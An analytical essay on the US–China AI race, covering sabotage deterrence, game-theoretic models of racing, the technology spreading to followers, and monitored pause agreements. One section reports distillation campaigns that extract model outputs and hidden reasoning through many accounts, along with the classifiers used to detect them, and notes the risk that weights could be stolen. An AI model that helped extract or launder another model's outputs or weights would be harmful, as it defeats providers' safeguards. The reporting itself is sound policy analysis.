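The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each can deter the other's sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. American leaders might also think a Chinese threat was a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

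The threat is also weakened because governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already at war and did not strike the American homeland, so these attacks are weak evidence about whether China would attack the United States in peacetime to slow its AI research.

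Even limited sabotage could escalate. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that escalation is a danger but attribute it to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. In their view, rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and agreed steps and better communication would make those attacks less likely to escalate.

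Their reply depends on whether governments would be tempted even without a doctrine encouraging them. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to start a war to secure AGI for itself or deny it to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, raises a dilemma because governments need to understand how powerful AI may become, but war is more likely if they believe it will be extremely powerful.

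Whether a laggard attacks can depend on how likely it thinks the leader is to dominate it. Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if dominated, and a strike has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this. The strike also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war in which the laggard would lose 300, an expected loss of 15. The laggard should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30 per cent. A briefing that raised its estimate from 20 to 40 per cent could therefore start a war, even if the leader's AI had not changed.

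In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if AI could never make such a strike possible. He writes that a country could avert attacks on its AI projects by protecting them so that attacks are likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or offering its rival something better than attacking, such as more openness or a share of the technology. The first two would weaken the threat that MAIM relies on, and the third would give the rival less reason to make it.

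Delaney roughly estimates the odds that Chinese threats would restrain the United States if it led the race. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three conditions hold.

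These are one analyst's guesses. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 would give 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States slows down because it expects an attack and China never has to attack.

### Does a worse catastrophe make states more careful?

Fear of nuclear war restrains states because the damage would be so great. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of an AI catastrophe would not have the same effect on its own, without the threat of sabotage.

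In Tan's model, two states can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, in which case the first state to deploy it gets all of *V*. Otherwise both states suffer damage of *D*. Deploying first is therefore worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. Because the expected damage is the same in both cases, a state would rather deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

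Deploying first can be better for a state than coming second, but worse than if nobody deployed. A state gains from deployment, compared with nobody deploying, only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for values of *V* below this threshold but high enough that deploying first is better than coming second. A state in this region deploys its AGI to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

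For a nuclear standoff, Tan uses the second formula as the threshold for a first strike, with *π* as the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The table shows the thresholds when *π* is 0.8 and *I* is 10.

| How large the prize must be | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To deploy AGI rather than come second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| To deploy AGI rather than have nobody deploy it | 37.5 | 262.5 |
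| To launch a nuclear first strike | 37.5 | 262.5 |

As the damage rises, a nuclear strike needs a larger prize to justify it, but deploying AGI first does not. The suicide region grows from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–262.5. Tan attributes this difference to retaliation, which can deter a nuclear strike but would be impossible against a rival whose AGI gave it complete dominance.

In the formulas, however, the contrast comes from what happens when a state waits. In the nuclear case, Tan assumes that if one state holds its fire, the other does too, so waiting prevents a catastrophe. In the AI case, he assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an AGI that is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so waiting doesn't change the risk.

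Suppose the AGI is worth 25 and the damage is 100, which puts both states in the suicide region. Deploying first is worth −10, coming second is worth −20, and the payoff is 0 if neither deploys. This is a trust dilemma, and a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If the damage is 1,000, deploying first is worth −190 and coming second −200, so a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 95 per cent likely to do so. A worse catastrophe therefore makes states more careful, unless they are certain that their rivals will deploy.

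Waiting can also help if it gives the rival time to make its AGI safer. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with research time. If the rival would deploy later, with a 90 per cent chance of safety instead of 80, the threshold for deploying first would rise from 12.5 to 25 at a damage of 100, and to 137.5 at a damage of 1,000. If a state instead thinks its rival is more careless, and gives the rival's AGI only a 75 per cent chance of being safe, the threshold falls to 6.25 at a damage of 100, and lower still at greater damage. Tan calls this extra motive to deploy first a "saviour premium". Some AI companies similarly fear that a less careful rival will win.

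Tan's assumption is most reasonable at the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody can stop it. He says his model applies to a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND covers an earlier stage, when both states can still choose. In that model, a high enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. They also argue that a state can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

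The ability to sabotage a rival's project would also change Tan's result. Suppose a state is certain that its rival will try to deploy, but has a better than even chance of stopping the attempt. If an AGI is worth 25 and the damage is 100, the state should wait, provided sabotage has little downside. If the damage is 1,000, it should wait even if its chance of stopping the rival is only slightly above 5 per cent. The option of sabotage could therefore restrain the state that has it as well as the target, because that state could avoid coming second without deploying first. A serious risk of war would offset some or all of this benefit.

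Tan prefers remedies that don't involve attacks. One is for the winner to share the prize. In the example with damage of 100, giving the loser 40 per cent would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together. His other remedy is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To raise the threshold to the same level, the deposit would have to be twice the damage each state would suffer, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the damage were global ruin. Sharing the prize is more practical, but the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise once it was dominant.

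### Slower, or only better hidden?

A threat of sabotage can both slow a race and push it into secrecy. Suppose a state could finish an exposed project in 12 months, with a 60 per cent chance that its rival would stop it. If the state hid and protected the project, it would need 18 months, but the rival's chance of stopping it would fall to 20 per cent. The state would probably choose protection, which raises its chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. The threat would have delayed the project by six months, but the rival would now know less about it and have fewer ways to stop it short of war. Iran responded similarly to the danger of attack by building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain.

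The threat can also be a reason to hurry. If a project has a 5 per cent chance of being stopped each month, it has a 54 per cent chance of surviving for 12 months and a 74 per cent chance of surviving for six. A state that expects attacks sooner or later gains by finishing quickly, especially if finishing would put it beyond its rivals' reach. Tying the threat to fully automated research alone, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would reduce this problem. A state that stayed short of that line would have no attack to fear and no reason to rush for that reason. Once it crossed the line, though, it would have a strong reason to get through the dangerous period as fast as possible.

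Better monitoring would not remove this motive. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race in its early stages, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. But near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Under MAIM, the laggard could attack the leader's project instead, which might prevent the unsafe deployment but could start a war.

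The effect of a threat also depends heavily on whether the state making it restrains its own AI development. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing implies that a country should slow its competitors as well as speed itself up. A state that sabotaged its rival while advancing at full speed would be acting on that argument, and its rival would have no reason to see the attacks as a call for restraint. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own in return for an American slowdown.

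Threats of attack could be used to enforce an agreement to limit AI development. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. An attack under such an agreement could still start a war. But the members would have agreed beforehand on the limit and how to check it, and each would know that it could avoid attack by keeping to the limit, as the others were doing. Without such an agreement, threats of sabotage seem more likely to make states protect and hide their projects than to make them stop.

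## How long does a lead last when rivals learn from the leader?

A country that can't stop a leader with threats can still learn from it. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's methods, outputs or models to its followers, who may read about them, imitate them, buy them or steal them. AI companies earn money by letting outsiders use their models, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Nuclear weapons spread much less easily. A country can keep warheads in a silo without helping its rivals build them, and although spies have stolen warhead designs, a rival with a stolen design still has to make the plutonium or enriched uranium.

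### How capability leaks

Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Researchers also spread methods when they change jobs or gossip. But leaders read their followers' papers and hire their staff too, so these channels help followers less than they seem to.

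Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, mostly helps the follower. Companies often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that early in 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. The newsletter ChinaTalk attributes a much larger campaign, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba in September.

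Followers can also wait for prices to fall. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments (simulated tasks for a model to practise on). According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers a few months later at a much lower price.

Followers can build on each other's open models, whose weights anyone can download. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, one explanation given for China's progress is that DeepSeek gives away a nearly frontier-level base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training.

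The most complete leak would be the theft of a leader's model weights. IFP, another Washington think tank, thinks that AI companies could not currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing them. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, a thief with enough chips to run it could use it to build the next model.

### How far ahead is the leader?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American model was last at the level of the best Chinese model. In data to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. At the end of 2025, the lag was about eight months because no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April.

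More recent estimates of the gap are similar or slightly shorter. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This is a rough guide to China's position, since nearly all the leading Chinese models in Epoch's earlier comparison were open. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

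Companies' own claims and benchmark scores can make the gap look smaller than it is. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that China had caught up, but scaling01 rejects that conclusion in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general.

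The gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by War on the Rocks. One country's models could still be months ahead at harder work, because Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer, and models can score similarly if both answer ordinary questions well.

Epoch AI's method probably understates the American lead because it dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Mythos at the end of December 2026. That would be a lag of ten months from February, when Anthropic began holding the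 model back, but only six from June, when it stopped. To correct for this, ChinaTalk adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch AI's average, which makes the lead about nine months.

Leads between American companies are shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 7 August 2025. Google passed it on 18 November with a score of 154, and Anthropic drew level six days later. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 152, too close to Google's score for the index to separate them reliably. By this measure OpenAI's lead lasted a little over three months.

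Some rivals appear to catch up within a week or two. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released a model similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than a week after Opus 4.6 came out. Nobody can train a large model on a rival's answers that quickly, so Z.ai must have been close already.

### What is following worth to China?

ChinaTalk reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP estimates, from how capability has grown with compute in the past, that this advantage by itself should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months.

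A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling is worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation is like having four times the compute. Epoch AI reached a roughly similar view, guessing that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not the tenfold shortage many followers face.

Estimates of the American compute advantage over China vary. IFP's August 2026 report puts it at about tenfold and the American lead at about eight months. It also cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a fivefold advantage and a lead of three to six months. If each doubling of compute adds roughly three months to the lead, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 11 months and a fivefold one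 about seven and a half. If the actual lead is nine months, a tenfold advantage would leave a shortfall of only two months to attribute to distillation.

The direct evidence on distillation is also thin. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 reasoning model, which DeepSeek used to train smaller models. Epoch AI compares the results on three tests:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | General maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
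|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student kept most of its teacher's ability, while the smallest lost much of it except on the easiest test. A follower therefore still needs enough compute to train and run a fairly large model, but it needs little data. Epoch AI says that about four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

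Sceptics think distillation only gives a follower a good start. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A follower needs its own compute for this. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the distillation campaigns Anthropic detected had very mixed effects, and notes that it is hard to know what else the companies collected.

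The steadiness of China's lag is weak evidence on whether its developers depend on distilling American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant lag of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than independent innovation. But we would also expect a constant lag if both countries' compute grew at the same rate, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't settle the question, because the White House says the company used both distilled data and banned American chips in Thailand.

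American companies have made distillation harder during 2026. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

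These are the companies' own figures, and they measure access to data rather than what Chinese models can do. A 90 per cent cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to the three companies in February. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

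Hiding a model's reasoning helps least in programming. A coding agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, where a distiller can record them and run tests to check whether the code works. Programming is also the most useful skill for automating AI research, so the capability that matters most for a race may be one of the hardest to protect.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

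Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. If *G* is the gap in capability, the follower advances each month by

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the progress from its own research and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. The further behind a follower is, the more it has left to learn and the faster it learns.

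Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeping pace. Call the leader's normal monthly progress one unit, so the gap is six units. The follower's own research provides 0.2 units a month and diffusion provides the other 0.8, which means that *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 13 per cent. Then the leader stops:

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
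| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

At its original speed, the follower would have caught up in six months, but it takes 12 because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. In general, a follower catches a halted leader after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would take six months, the same as its lag.

In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. Diffusion then closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share; Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they would require. In a simpler version of the calculation with the same catch-up time, diffusion accounts for 94 per cent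 of the follower's progress if it is four months behind and 58 per cent if it is eight months behind.

A leader that only slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the example, if the leader moved at half speed, the gap would shrink from six units and level off at 2.25. If it moved at a tenth of its normal speed, which is below the follower's own rate of 0.2, it would lose the lead after about 16 months.

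The half-speed leader would stay ahead, but with a smaller safety margin. With a gap of 2.25 units, it could stop completely for only seven months without losing the lead, instead of 12. The usual measure of lag, in months, would understate much of this loss. The follower would be 4.5 months behind instead of six, although the gap in capability would have shrunk by more than 60 per cent.

In Gan's full calibration, a leader can stay ahead by putting a constant share of as little as 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If the leader puts in 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The common rule that Gan calculated for three laboratories in the same country allowed only 0.06 per cent for 69 months, so a foreign rival that kept racing would overtake them after one to two years.

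Even so, pausing alone could greatly reduce the risk before then. Gan puts the global probability of catastrophe at 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause for that long. These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps through defensive action. If each programme remains dangerous until it finishes, the full risk from the follower's unsafe development remains, and pausing achieves far less.

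### How much lead would an American slowdown cost?

The common claim that Chinese companies depend on copying American models is hard to reconcile with another common claim, that they would race past the United States if it slowed down. mtslive's *America First* points out that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow both countries without a treaty.

ChinaTalk applies this argument to two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies have to use less compute or less AI in their research. ChinaTalk predicts that this would shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability requires a multiple of the compute used for the last. By the rule above, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

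In the second case, companies keep developing AI at full speed but wait longer to release it. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by learning from American models, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese companies would get each new model to learn from six months later, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

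Holding back releases protects a lead only against rivals who learn from released models. It does not stop staff from changing jobs or hackers from stealing weights. It also would not slow progress at the frontier, as ChinaTalk acknowledges.

Diffusion also gives an American company that slows down much less protection against other American companies. OpenAI and Google can reach the next level of capability without copying Anthropic, so if Anthropic waits a month, it may lose a full month to them. A company that slows down alone could therefore lose a lot of ground to its American rivals even if the United States keeps most of its lead over China. This makes diffusion a better argument for national rules than for one company restraining itself.

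The case for national restraint depends heavily on how fast China could advance unaided. On IFP's figures, a Chinese company with no help would reach today's American frontier in about 13 months. If the United States halted, it would stay ahead for at most about 13 months, close to Gan's figure of 12. But the two accounts differ on what happens if the leader only slows down. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is so weak that a slow leader can stay ahead. If China instead advanced at the present American pace from 13 months behind, a United States moving at half that pace would lose its lead within 26 months, or sooner if China kept learning from it.

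The opposing view is that a slowdown would give China the lead, and that a small delay would grow into a large one. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA puede beneficiar* argues that if a company delays a model by six months, its rivals gain customers, data from those customers, and revenue to pay for the next model, as well as six months of development. Some Chinese models already cost 60 to 90 per cent less than American ones, so customers who stop seeing improvements in American models have a reason to switch.

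This effect is real but probably limited for now. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones, and export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to turn extra revenue into frontier chips. The argument is also much weaker against ordinary safety rules than against a long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety measures might set America back by 1 or 2 per cent, compared with its tenfold compute advantage. If that means 2 per cent less compute, the lead would shrink by about three days.

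Diffusion can both weaken and strengthen the incentive to race. It makes winning less valuable, since the loser soon learns what the winner knows. In Gan's model of laboratories that publish every finding immediately, this was enough to end the contest between them. But when a lead lasts for months, its holder may feel pressure to use it before it disappears. IFP estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. A government that sees its lead this way will think it loses a lot by pausing for even a month.

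Doubt about the length of the lead adds to the pressure. If the true gap in the example were three units instead of six, the leader could stop for eight months instead of 12. A government that planned a ten-month pause would keep its lead if the gap were six units but lose it if the gap were three. It might reasonably refuse to pause until it knew more about its rival. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would leave more room for such errors.

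A slowdown shrinks the lead more at some stages than at others. Gan finds that when the follower is racing, two kinds of domestic rule make the leader's programme safer but raise the total risk to the world. One is a monthly limit on risk, and the other is a delay before companies may use a new model for AI research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. Both slow the leader mainly near the end of the period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A rule that sets aside a minimum share of compute for other uses avoids this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period.

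## What happens to agreements and threats when capability keeps growing?

Between the two world wars, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down a simple model of an arms race. Each side adds arms in proportion to what its rival has, and cuts back in proportion to the burden of what it already has itself. If the two stocks are *x* and *y*, then *x* changes each year by

*ky* − *ax* + *g*,

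where *k* is the reaction rate, *a* is the burden rate, and *g* is the grievance or ambition that would make a side arm even against an unarmed rival. The other stock follows the same rule.

When both sides have the same burden rate *a* and reaction rate *k*, the race settles if *a*² is larger than *k*². It settles when *a* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.2, because 0.09 is larger than 0.04. If grievance adds one unit a year, each side builds up to ten units and stops.

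AI helps with AI research, whereas missiles don't help build more missiles. Richardson's model has no term for this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each side's capability also adds 0.15 of itself every year. The net burden rate falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and its square, 0.0225, is below 0.04, the product of the two sides' reaction rates. The race no longer settles, and in the long run both stocks grow by 5 per cent a year without limit.

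This result requires both the rivalry and the extra growth. If neither side reacted to the other, each would stop at about 6.7 units. If an agreement halved the reaction rate to 0.1, the race would also settle, but at 20 units. But if capability added more than 30% of itself each year, each side's capability would keep growing even if it ignored its rival.

The states in Richardson's model react out of habit and never look ahead or negotiate, so the example can't predict what governments would do. AI companies also sell what they build, so their spending burdens them less than a missile force burdens a state. The example does show why it matters how much AI speeds up its own development.

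### Does AI research already feed itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. But ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Acceleration sustains itself only if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

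Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been around 9 per cent. Over ten points, research productivity would grow to about 2.4 times its starting level at 9 per cent, compared with four times at 15 per cent. The 9 per cent is a rough calculation from what AI engineers report about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

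Human researchers could remain the bottleneck on this acceleration if AI agents lack the judgment to choose good research questions. Companies also need chips to test ideas, and past progress in algorithms has depended on growing compute. Even if the threshold is crossed, the acceleration may end when one of these inputs runs short.

An estimate below the threshold for runaway growth is good news, but it doesn't mean AI progress is slowing. Companies are still adding chips and people, and AI makes both more productive. As in the extended Richardson example, growth that wouldn't run away on its own can still do so when two rivals each build in response to the other.

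### Small concessions and sudden jumps

Rivals can respond to growing power by bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory again in every period. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Holding more territory improves a state's odds if there is a war in the next period, so conceding territory encourages the other state to demand more later.

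In the model, the state facing these demands doesn't fight at once, as long as a small transfer of territory changes the odds only slightly. The state making the offers takes a slice just small enough that resisting isn't worth a war, then takes another.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Each state values a period at 0.9 times the one before, and a war does each side damage equal to what the whole territory yields in one period. The state making the offers then takes 1 per cent of the territory per period, so it needs 50 periods to absorb a rival that starts with half. If territory did not affect the odds of winning, the same state would take 10 per cent immediately and then stop. The rival concedes more slowly when it expects further demands, but it keeps conceding until it has nothing left.

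The outcome changes if strength depends less on territory. If each percentage point of territory lost lowers the smaller state's chance of winning a war by only half a point, the slicing stops at a 70–30 split, where that state still has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If each point lost lowers the chance by two points, each slice makes the next one larger until the smaller state has lost everything.

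War becomes likely when a small concession causes a large jump in power. Fearon's example is a river between two capitals. Suppose each state holds its own bank, and the stronger one has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. With the costs above, it expects 6 from war and 5 from keeping its half forever, so it wants more. But gaining any ground on the far bank would make it certain to conquer the rest.

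The weaker state expects a payoff of 2 from fighting now. If it gives up even a narrow strip, it gets at most 0.5 in the current period and nothing afterwards, because the stronger state can't commit to stopping at the strip. It therefore fights, although a permanent 65–35 split would be worth 6.5 to its rival and 3.5 to itself.

Concessions over chips seem more likely to shift power gradually than suddenly. Governments can divide a chip allowance finely, and in Gan's model doubling a laboratory's compute speeds up its research by only about 41 per cent at a given level of capability. Giving up a few per cent of the allowance wouldn't leave a country helpless. Allowing AI to take over AI research entirely could shift power suddenly if research then accelerated sharply. So could a model that found a way to track a rival's nuclear submarines. Nobody knows whether such jumps exist or where they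 are, which makes it hard for two governments to agree on how far to stay from them.

### An agreement that runs out of time

In Fearon's model, each state can see what the other holds, but a government that has agreed to pause AI development may cheat in secret. Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A leader and a follower six months behind consider stopping capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader proposes how closely they will monitor each other. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays for the monitoring and then chooses to pause or secretly advance.

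Monitoring exposes a secret advance at a random time, or not at all. The country that kept its word can restart its own programme if it finds out within the response window, the time during which it can still answer the advance. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| What happens | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
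| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures are based on an assumed risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances, and 40 per cent if both do. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If each side can monitor the other, the threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. A cheat who is caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent.

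At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, however, and their compute doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits before cheating, the faster it can advance when it does. Monitoring must therefore work faster to keep the same 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, and Gan assumes that its cost rises in proportion:

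| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What pausing is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The agreement is worth the same as racing at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, neither country has a reason to renew the agreement, even though neither has cheated and the capability gap has not changed since the first day.

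The inspection standard would have to tighten as the pause went on, because inspectors could meet a fixed standard and still catch a breach too late. Suppose they promise to detect any breach within a year, which is just good enough at the start of the pause. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

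### What moves the date?

The length of the agreement is sensitive to several of these assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which pausing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
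| The follower gets 41 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause run for nearly its full length. After month 31.8, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research works differently, by reducing the risk during a pause. Gan assumes that the follower's safety programme is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader's safety work, and inspectors can confirm that it does, the simulated risk of catastrophe during the pause falls by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries can then accept more monitoring and have less to gain by cheating.

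Rivals find it harder to agree when they are more equal, because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up. Such a follower, if it had the leader's compute and was six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin a pause. China would therefore be an easier partner if it depended heavily on American models than if it could keep pace alone.

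The United States shouldn't necessarily widen its lead before negotiating. Halving the rate of diffusion would help by lengthening the follower's catch-up time by almost three months. But a larger lead may convince the follower that it has less to gain from the deal. If the leader expected a race to give it 55 per cent of the control over AI, instead of half, the date would come earlier, at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

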